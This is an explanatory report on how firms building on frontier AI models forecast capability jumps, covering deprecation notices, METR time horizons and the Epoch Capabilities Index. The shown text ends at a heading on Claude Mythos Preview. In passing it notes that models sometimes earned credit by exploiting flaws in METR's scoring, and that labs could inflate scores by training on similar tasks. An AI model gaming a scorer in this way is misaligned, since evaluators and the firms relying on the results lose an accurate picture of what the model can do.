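# How downstream firms forecast capability jumps in the AI models they depend on

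## What does a firm that builds on another company's AI model need to forecast?

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many more organisations build products on these models, or run part of their operations on them, without having trained a model themselves. These downstream firms gain when a new model improves their product, and lose when it breaks the product or makes it unnecessary. They usually cannot try a new model before its release, so they have to guess what it will do when they make ordinary business decisions, such as which features to build, how many people to hire and what price to promise a customer for next year.

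### From the lab to the end customer

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and call the recipient "downstream". They started from 36 model providers, ran automated searches of public documents, and found links among about 9,700 organisations. Chip designers and manufacturers are furthest upstream, followed by cloud companies, AI labs, firms that build applications, and the businesses and consumers who use those applications. The map omits private deals and is densest around the large providers where the search began, so it shows the chain's shape better than its size. Cen and colleagues argue that the organisations furthest upstream can set prices and terms of access for everyone below them because they control scarce inputs.

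The legal software startup Harvey, for example, builds on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. It serves law firms and companies' own legal teams, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Harvey's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and gets text back through an application programming interface (API), so Harvey never holds the model itself. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that firms in this position may have no insight into how the model works inside.

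Some downstream firms also fine-tune a model, training it further on their own data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) treats the fine-tuned model as a joint product, to which the lab contributes the model and computing power and the downstream firm contributes specialist data and expertise. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs either. A firm that relied on this service to correct a model's weaknesses on its own tasks now depends more on the models OpenAI releases.

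A firm can pin its product to a "snapshot", a fixed version of the model whose behaviour stays consistent, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation describes. The supplier can also switch the product to a new version. In its *Retired models policy*, Databricks, which resells access to models, set 19 November 2026 as the date for automatically redirecting calls for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The price was the same, but any product still calling the old model would then run on the new one, whether or not its maker had tested it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that where organisations communicate badly, a flaw in one such update can spread to many products.

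Pinning a model version only delays a forced switch, because labs retire old models to free capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* policy gives customers at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, after which requests to it fail. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. An older copy of its *Model Deprecations* page, whose latest entry is from September 2024, promised six months' notice for most models. OpenAI still promises six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for previews. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4.1.

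Intermediaries can shorten the notice further. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives users of its cloud platform 14 days' notice. Firms that receive a warning then have to pass it on to their own customers. For example, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told customers of its automation platform that workflows still using either of two Claude models would fail.

### What the firm has to guess

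Redmere, an invented firm, sells contract review software to companies' legal departments. When a customer uploads a supplier's contract, the software sends it through an API to a frontier model, compares each clause with the customer's rules and proposes edits. Redmere employs a dozen reviewers who check the edits on contracts above a certain value. Customers pay a fixed annual subscription.

Redmere would first like to know when the next model is coming, since most of its customers renew in January. The lab usually hasn't promised a date. An engineer's post, tianpan.co's *The AI Roadmap Priced In a Model That Doesn't Exist Yet*, points out that a feature designed around an unreleased model depends on a vendor's internal schedule, a risk that most plans leave out. Release also doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered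 the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Legion LegalTech, a firm much like Redmere, sued the US over the Fable suspension. It makes drafting and case-management tools on Anthropic's models and has developers in Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*), though as the plaintiff it had reason to stress the harm. The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, but a firm that had just moved its product to Fable 5 would have had to move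 it back within a day.

Outsiders measure general capability more than anything else, mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A capability jump is a gain clearly larger than the recent trend would predict. If each of the last four models added about five points to a benchmark score, a gain of six from the next model continues the trend, while a gain of twenty is a jump. Once the best models score 96 or 97 out of 100, even a much better model can add only a few points, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. This saturation often sets in within two years of a leading benchmark's release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Analysts therefore also use broader measures, such as the length of task a model can finish (its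 time horizon) or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Redmere wants to know which of its own tasks a model will soon do without a reviewer. A model might master finding renewal dates and spotting unusual caps on liability, yet still fail at judging whether to accept such a cap from a supplier the customer cannot replace. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the legal AI company Legora tried the model on checking every figure in a set of draft accounts against the supporting records, and that Legora's software got through 41 documents in a single run within minutes. Legora was describing its own product, but a firm in that business would have wanted to know this kind of fact six months earlier.

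Better search tools and instructions can bring a task within reach without a new model. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes a product that combines GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and a set of instructions. On 200 legal research questions, it passed the correctness check 54% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the same model with ordinary web search. OpenAI chose the benchmark, so the gap may overstate the product's advantage. Still, a forecast that covered only the next model's raw ability would have missed this gain of about 15 percentage points.

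A firm needs to forecast reliability separately because small changes in it can have large effects. Suppose a contract has 40 clauses and the model handles each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole contract right is *p* to the power of 40, which is about 45% when *p* is 98%, 82% when it is 99.5%, and 96% when it is 99.9%. Real errors cluster in the difficult contracts, so the actual figures would differ, but a gain of a point and a half per clause could still determine whether Redmere needs its reviewers on routine work. Even progress that follows the existing trend can surprise Redmere if it crosses the level of reliability its customers will accept.

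Reliability can also fall. According to the tianpan.co post, overall scores rose when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, but many users found it worse at their particular tasks. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it added a safety filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often and passed blocked requests to an older model. The underlying model was the same, but some customers would have got different answers.

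The model's price matters most to firms that have promised their own customers a fixed price. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed*, a developer with a high-volume product asks about the retirement of GPT-5 mini and notes that the apparent replacement, GPT-5.4 mini, costs more. By November 2026 OpenAI was recommending a different replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, so the model to budget for had also changed. If Redmere spends 15% of its revenue on the model and the replacement costs twice as much per contract, it will spend 30%, and it cannot raise its prices until the subscriptions come up for renewal.

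Finally, the firm needs to forecast whether the lab will start selling contract review itself. This has already happened in legal software. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists legal product launches by Anthropic in May 2026, Google in August, OpenAI in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft's product reviews contracts against a customer's rules and writes tracked changes into Word, where lawyers already work. Microsoft says that more than 1,800 early users kept about 70% of its suggested edits, but it published no result on an independent legal benchmark. *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) announced more tools for legal teams in late October.

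OpenAI's choice of leader for its legal business should interest Redmere even more. It hired Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of Ironclad, which had built contract review on OpenAI's models, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*. The labs still work with the specialists, though. All four products connect to the specialist tools that lawyers already use, and Microsoft lists Harvey and Legora among its partners. One company can be a downstream firm's supplier, sales channel and competitor at once. Benchmark scores are little help in predicting this because it depends on the lab's commercial strategy.

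### Why timing matters as much as accuracy

Lead time is how long a firm needs to change its product, staffing or security once it has decided to. A forecast helps only if the gap between the day the firm receives it and the day the change happens is at least as long as the firm's lead time. For Redmere, with invented lead times, the position looks like this:

| What changes | What Redmere must do | Lead time | Warning it can count on |
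|---|---|---|---|
| The lab retires the model in its product | Test a replacement, rewrite instructions, recheck customers' rules | 10 weeks | 60 days from Anthropic; usually six months from OpenAI; 14 days through DigitalOcean |
| The replacement costs more | Change subscription prices | Up to 12 months | No more than the retirement notice |
| A model can review routine contracts alone | Retrain reviewers, change what it sells | 9 months | None |
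| The lab sells a rival product | Move into specialist work or become a partner | 12 months | None |

Retirement is the easiest of these to manage. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is shorter than the ten weeks Redmere needs, but Redmere can start early because the replacement is often available well before the notice goes out, and Anthropic publishes a tentative date before which it does not expect to retire each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

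Redmere has no such help with automation. Suppose it learns on 1 March, with near certainty, that a model due on 1 June will review routine contracts unaided. Redmere needs nine months to prepare, so it will be ready in December, six months late. A much less certain forecast the previous August, putting the chance at 40%, would have been more useful, provided Redmere was willing to act on it. If preparing costs $150,000 and would save $600,000 should the model arrive, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 25%. A firm with cheaper options could sensibly act at 10%, and one short of cash might wait. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about governments and investors, noting that two people can accept the same forecast and reasonably decide differently.

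A firm can also cut its lead time. If Redmere keeps a private test set (its own unpublished tasks to run on each new model) and can switch models by changing a setting, its lead time might fall from ten weeks to two. The time needed to retrain a dozen people will not shrink in the same way.

### Where forecasts come from

In a RAND review mostly drafted by language models under human direction and checking, Sarma and colleagues sort the methods for predicting advanced AI into expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models based on computing power, and the extrapolation of past results. The review is about the arrival of human-level AI, while Redmere is much more concerned with next spring's release. But a downstream firm draws on the same methods, which for its purposes amount to extrapolating trends and using human judgement, and it can also use inside information from the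 labs.

Extrapolating a trend means extending a line through past benchmark scores or past growth in computing power. Anyone can do it with public data, and it can give Redmere a reasonable idea of general capability a year out, which matches the longest lead times in the table. It cannot predict a jump, because a jump is a departure from the trend, but it can show how large past departures were.

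Human forecasters can consider facts that never appear in a score, such as Boehmig's move to OpenAI. Redmere could also ask a panel of forecasters its exact question, whether any frontier lab will sell a contract review tool by next October. But it would be hard to know whose answer to trust. Sarma and colleagues find that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes, so there is little to check a forecaster's confidence against.

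The labs know the most, including their planned prices and the products they are building. Sarma and colleagues think the labs are best placed to track how much AI is speeding up their own research, but expect competitive pressure to make them reluctant to share what they find. Suppliers reveal some of what they know through early access programmes, which let selected customers use a product before its general release. Microsoft began early access to its contract review tool in April 2026 and released it to all Copilot customers in October. A firm watching that programme had six months' warning of a rival product inside Word, half of what Redmere would need.

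## How are benchmark trends extrapolated, and how much can the results be trusted?

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs to score models released years apart on one scale and fit a line through the scores. Single benchmarks saturate too quickly for this, but two broader measures last longer. One is the time horizons from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, and the other is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

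### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures models' abilities in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR has since changed its tasks but kept the definition.

METR first times people on a set of tasks. For most of 2026, the set had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the answer. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one slow worker doesn't dominate the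 result. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 16, or about two and a half hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7 hours.

Next, METR gives the model six independent attempts at every task. Its staff look for runs in which the model earned credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. All this takes at least a week or two, and METR skips some models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, had no published horizon in May 2026. So Redmere might wait weeks after a release for the figure, or never get one.

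METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a chance of success:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log2(h / L)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *L* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *L* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and β is 0.6, a value invented for convenience. Its predicted chance of success is 65% on a 13.5-hour task, 35% on a 54-hour task, and 80% on a task of about 5.4 hours, so its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

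A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Redmere's reviewers know their customers' rules and past disputes, so they would need less time for the same work.

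A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length tends to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR found this when it examined GPT-5, whose time horizon was then measured at about two and a quarter hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of pairings of a model with a task, every attempt ended the same way, whereas METR's method would have implied about 60% if attempts were independent. If a firm's model fails a task twice, a third attempt will probably not help.

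The 80% horizon adds less information than it seems to, though it sounds closer to what a business needs. METR (2026) explained in a January note that its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard ends separately. A model that improves on very long tasks can flatten the curve and end up with a lower 80% horizon, even though it has become no worse at anything. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% figures are off by a factor of about ten. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It has no measurements at the 99.5% per-clause reliability that Redmere cares about.

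### Extending the line

METR plots each horizon against the model's release date on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. The slope gives the doubling time. If *h0* is today's best horizon and *D* is the doubling time in months, the best horizon *t* months from now is

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/D)

and the wait until the horizon reaches a target *H* is

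t = D × log2(H / h0)

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than either linear growth in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also considered a curve that levels off, but it had seen no sign of slowing, and without a visible bend in the data, small changes in the points would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

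In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months. They found that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose results a program can check. A working month is about 160 hours, which is 2.57 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in about nine months, in August 2027. At seven months per doubling, the rate METR first reported in 2025, they would reach it in about 18 months, in May 2028.

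Redmere needs nine months to retrain its reviewers, so it would have to start now if the first date is right but could wait another nine months if the second is. Both dates are for software work, however. METR measured other kinds of task and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. If contract review were ten times behind software and growing at the same speed, it would lag by 3.3 doublings, or a year. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and found that such horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the family of tasks, so they are not fixed for a given model.

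The doubling time also depends on which models the line passes through and which tasks they attempted. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it published both versions in *Time Horizon 1.1*:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
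| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Fitting the trend to a shorter period shows a recent change of pace sooner, but the period includes fewer models, so one unusual release moves the line further. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, within the range for recent models but slower than the fastest estimate. The choice of period affects forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she forecast in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The best measured model stood at about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20. She raised her estimate a little in case growth had sped up. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released a few weeks later.

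### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index has no natural unit, but it covers far more ground. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the idea from item-response theory, the statistics that exam designers use to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. A pupil who passes hard questions must be able, and a question that only able pupils pass must be hard. Ho and colleagues treat models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions:

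score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

*C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. No model was tested on every benchmark, but the overlaps put them all on one scale, much as two chess players who never met can be ranked through opponents they share. The formula would fit equally well if every capability and difficulty were raised by the same amount, or if they were all multiplied by a constant and the slopes divided by it. They therefore set the scale by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande,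 a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. On this scale, the original GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 had 2.09 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

The same formula predicts scores on a single benchmark. Suppose GPT-4.5 passed 23% of the tasks in Redmere's private test set and GPT-5 passed 61%. Those two results fix the slope at about 3 and the difficulty at about 2.5. A year of average progress after GPT-5 raises capability to 3.20, for which the formula predicts a score of 89%. Another year gives 98%. Reaching 99.5% takes a capability of about 4.26, almost three years after GPT-5, because each extra unit of capability adds less as the score nears the top. The forecast for 99.5% is the least trustworthy, since two results from the middle of the curve are weak evidence about its upper end, and errors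 in the test may keep any model from a perfect score.

Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual benchmark scores using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average score. It averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. One number per model cannot capture this specialisation, so a firm whose work resembles coding would see different errors from one that reads scanned documents. Ho and colleagues also suspect that they overrate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. Scores on a new, hard test may therefore rise sooner than the formula predicts.

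The index and METR's horizons largely agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had measured to fit a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 when they used single benchmarks instead of the index. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year on the index means that the time horizon doubles about every four months. Modest uncertainty about capability also becomes very large uncertainty about the time horizon. For October 2028, they forecast a capability of around 4.4, which corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

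Epoch AI maintains the public version as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which uses a different unit. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record by five points, which would take more than four months at that rate. Extending the same rate from that score gives about 188 by November 2027.

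The rate itself may be changing. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the ECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the leading labs together gained 28 points a year, the best score in November 2027 would be 202, a year ahead of the slower trend. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible readings.

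Redmere could not tell from an index value of 188 or 202 what a model can do with a contract. Hong (2026) tried the two models at the top of the index on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### How wrong could a time horizon forecast be?

A forecast made with the formula can go wrong through the starting horizon, the doubling time or the shape of the curve.

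METR treats the time each task takes a human as exact, although it is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. METR drops failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are, and including them raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's human testers were all faster or slower than average by about as much as people normally differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

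The doubling time holds up because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length can change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one likely error of this kind. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its time estimates for those tasks are too short. METR would then have understated the horizons of the newest models, which it judges mostly on long tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than 3.6 months.

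The data are weakest for long tasks. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, only five had measured times. This is partly because measuring them takes so much skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours. Adding long tasks does make the estimates more precise. Doubling their number cut the upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

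Even so, by 2026 the set had too few hard tasks to measure the top models precisely. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. METR (2026) had pointed out in a March note that small changes in the analysis matter more when few tasks separate the top models. Fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' horizons on the original set, so one or two lucky successes moved a horizon noticeably. It also argued that a lab could raise its score by training on similar tasks.

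METR's November update partly fixed the shortage. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also describes open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse than on coding.

The shape of the curve is harder to check. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for a model by the same amount, whether the time goes from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and fitted a spline, a flexible curve. It was nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly harder for models than two-minute tasks. A model in that range could therefore raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 with a small gain in ability, while going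 from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger one. The two steps look the same on METR's chart because both multiply the horizon by ten.

Their evidence is good. They split the tasks into five groups, keeping each family of related tasks together, then fitted the curve on four groups and predicted results on the fifth. The flexible curve did better than METR's approach on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two methods give nearly the same results. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and the overall ability score they computed for each model tracked METR's published horizons almost perfectly. Redmere has no reason to discard the 27-hour figure because of this.

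Firms have reason to be careful when extrapolating past about 30 hours, where METR's older tasks stop, because difficulty may not keep rising evenly with task length. If models found 40-hour and 150-hour tasks about equally hard, a modest improvement would move the time horizon quickly through that range and look like a jump. If difficulty rose steeply instead, steady progress would look like a stall.

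Moss's post adds that four reasonable curves fit METR's past data about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. How much that matters depends on how far ahead a firm looks. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the formula and some simple variations on it give these waits:

| Assumption | Months to 160 hours (a working month) | Months to 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|
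| Doubling every 3.6 months | 9 | 22 |
| Same, but the true starting horizon is 2.3 times higher | 5 | 18 |
| Same, but the true starting horizon is 2.3 times lower | 14 | 27 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 8 | 17 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 10 | 29 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 | 43 |

Within a year, a gentle bend in the curve hardly matters, and most of the forecast error comes from a wrong starting point or doubling time. Over two years or more, bends matter too, and the forecast range becomes too wide to plan around. Redmere's lead times are all a year or less, so it can largely ignore the dispute over the curve's shape. It would do better to work out how far models' performance on its own tasks lags behind their performance on METR's.

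### Old tests, new tests and missing data

Growth measured across two versions of a test can mislead. On the 228-task set, METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A year later, the best models reached 27 hours on the new, harder set. That fivefold gain implies a doubling time of about five months, much longer than the 3.6 months METR reports. The change of tasks could explain the entire difference.

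*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined an earlier change of this kind, using seven models that METR had measured on both the 170-task and 228-task versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to a gain of about 2.3 times on the new one (a slope of 1.206 on the logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390). The new version therefore stretched the scale as well as shifting it, which fits METR's finding that progress over the same period looked faster on the new tasks. Seven models are too few to measure the stretch precisely. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models measured on both versions, and collecting that many gets harder as labs withdraw old models.

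Costa originally set out to forecast capability from training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. A link between the two would be valuable to downstream firms, because outsiders can see data centres being built long before the models trained in them appear. But as of August 2026, the public record had too little data for this. Of the 62 models in the audit, 43 had a compute estimate and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. The overlap was small because labs mostly don't publish the compute used for their closed models, while none of the 35 models that anyone can download had a horizon.

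Costa chose the 62 models for this purpose and doesn't claim the list is complete, so the exact proportions could differ in a wider sample. But the pattern is unlikely to come from how Costa chose the models, since it follows from what labs choose to disclose and what METR chooses to test. Filling the gaps by assuming the missing models resemble the seven would mean assuming that secretive labs are like open ones.

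The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. By Costa's measure of concentration, the whole collection is equivalent to about 1.85 equally sized sources. Those 52 results share tasks, scoring rules and human testers, so an error in any of these would affect all of them. Fifty points close to a line are therefore weaker confirmation than they appear. The ECI provides some check on METR's results, but it has its own shared assumptions, and Ho and colleagues fitted their conversion to METR's data. A second organisation timing its own people on its own long tasks would be more useful than another re-analysis of the existing results.

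### Does capability have a unit?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* that claims such as "this model was a big leap" need a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. AI capability has no such scale, and more data would not provide one. Benchmarks can rank models, but a five-point gain might be trivial on one part of a test and transformative on another.

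The same progress looks different on the two main scales. A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on Epoch AI's original scale is equivalent to a time horizon that multiplies by 7.6 every year. The first plots as a straight line and the second as an exponential curve, and no measurement can settle which is the true picture. In Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, even human hours, the more concrete unit, changed meaning.

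The choice of scale weakens some uses of trends more than others. It undermines statements like "AI is improving twice as fast as last year" unless they name the scale. It also complicates the definition of a capability jump, since a gain clearly above trend in hours can be exactly on trend on a logarithmic scale. A forecast that the best score on a named test will pass a given level by a given month avoids this problem, because anyone can check it without deciding how much better the model has become. Redmere's question about routine contracts calls for this kind of forecast. The firm needs a pass mark, such as 99.5% of clauses correct on its own test set, and an estimate of when a model will reach it.

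## When have models jumped ahead of the trend, and was there any warning?

Redmere has to assume a rate of improvement to estimate when a model will reach its pass mark, and that rate has changed more than once since 2023. Progress sped up in 2024. It also seems to have been faster since late 2025, at least at Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was months ahead of the company's own trend.

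### The 2024 acceleration

The best score on the ECI grew about 90% faster in the two years to late 2025 than in the two years before, and Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Both dates are close to the release of the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024. Labs train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, often ones a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

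Epoch AI's scores for some of the record-setting models show how the change looked from one release to the next:

| Model | Released | ECI score | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 1.5 in 13 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 5.1 in six weeks |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | 4.1 in four months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 5.9 in three months |
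| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 4.5 in four months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.2 in four months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 4.0 in three months |

On Epoch AI's index, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, and the trend from there to GPT-4 Turbo rose about four points a year. A forecaster who extended that trend in April 2024 would have predicted a score of about 130 for the end of the year, but o1 scored 142. Nobody could have made this exact forecast at the time, because Epoch AI had not yet built the index.

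The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range is 125 to 134 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 131 to 138 for o1-mini, so the earliest reasoning models might have been no better than the best older one. The range for o1, 140 to 144, is above both. Even with today's index, an outsider could not have been confident of a large gain until December 2024.

Just before then, in November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported that leading labs were getting disappointing results from making their models bigger. The reports seem to have been right about scaling. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI had not trained to reason, scored 137 in February 2025, five points below the two-month-old o1. But the reports were a poor guide to overall progress, because the labs had found another way to improve their models. Reuters described the techniques behind o1 in its article, so a careful reader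 had some warning that the slowdown might not last.

Showing that a trend has bent is difficult, because a curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit past scores better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by how well they predict data left out of the fit. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed the later scores. They then added the remaining models one at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again each time. They ranked the curves by their typical error over the six months after each cut-off, then dropped one model at a time to see whether the best curve changed.

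Progress accelerated on three of the four measures the researchers tested: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

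The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best, though only about a year of its data predates reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on contract review may have accelerated less.

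Epoch AI's test partly reproduces a forecaster's position but benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models in June 2024, because none existed yet. The first published hint came in March 2025, when METR's original report on time horizons noted a possible speed-up in 2024 based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. If Redmere had acted on that hint and needed nine months to retrain its reviewers, it would have finished in December 2025, 15 months after the first reasoning model came out.

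### Claude Mythos Preview

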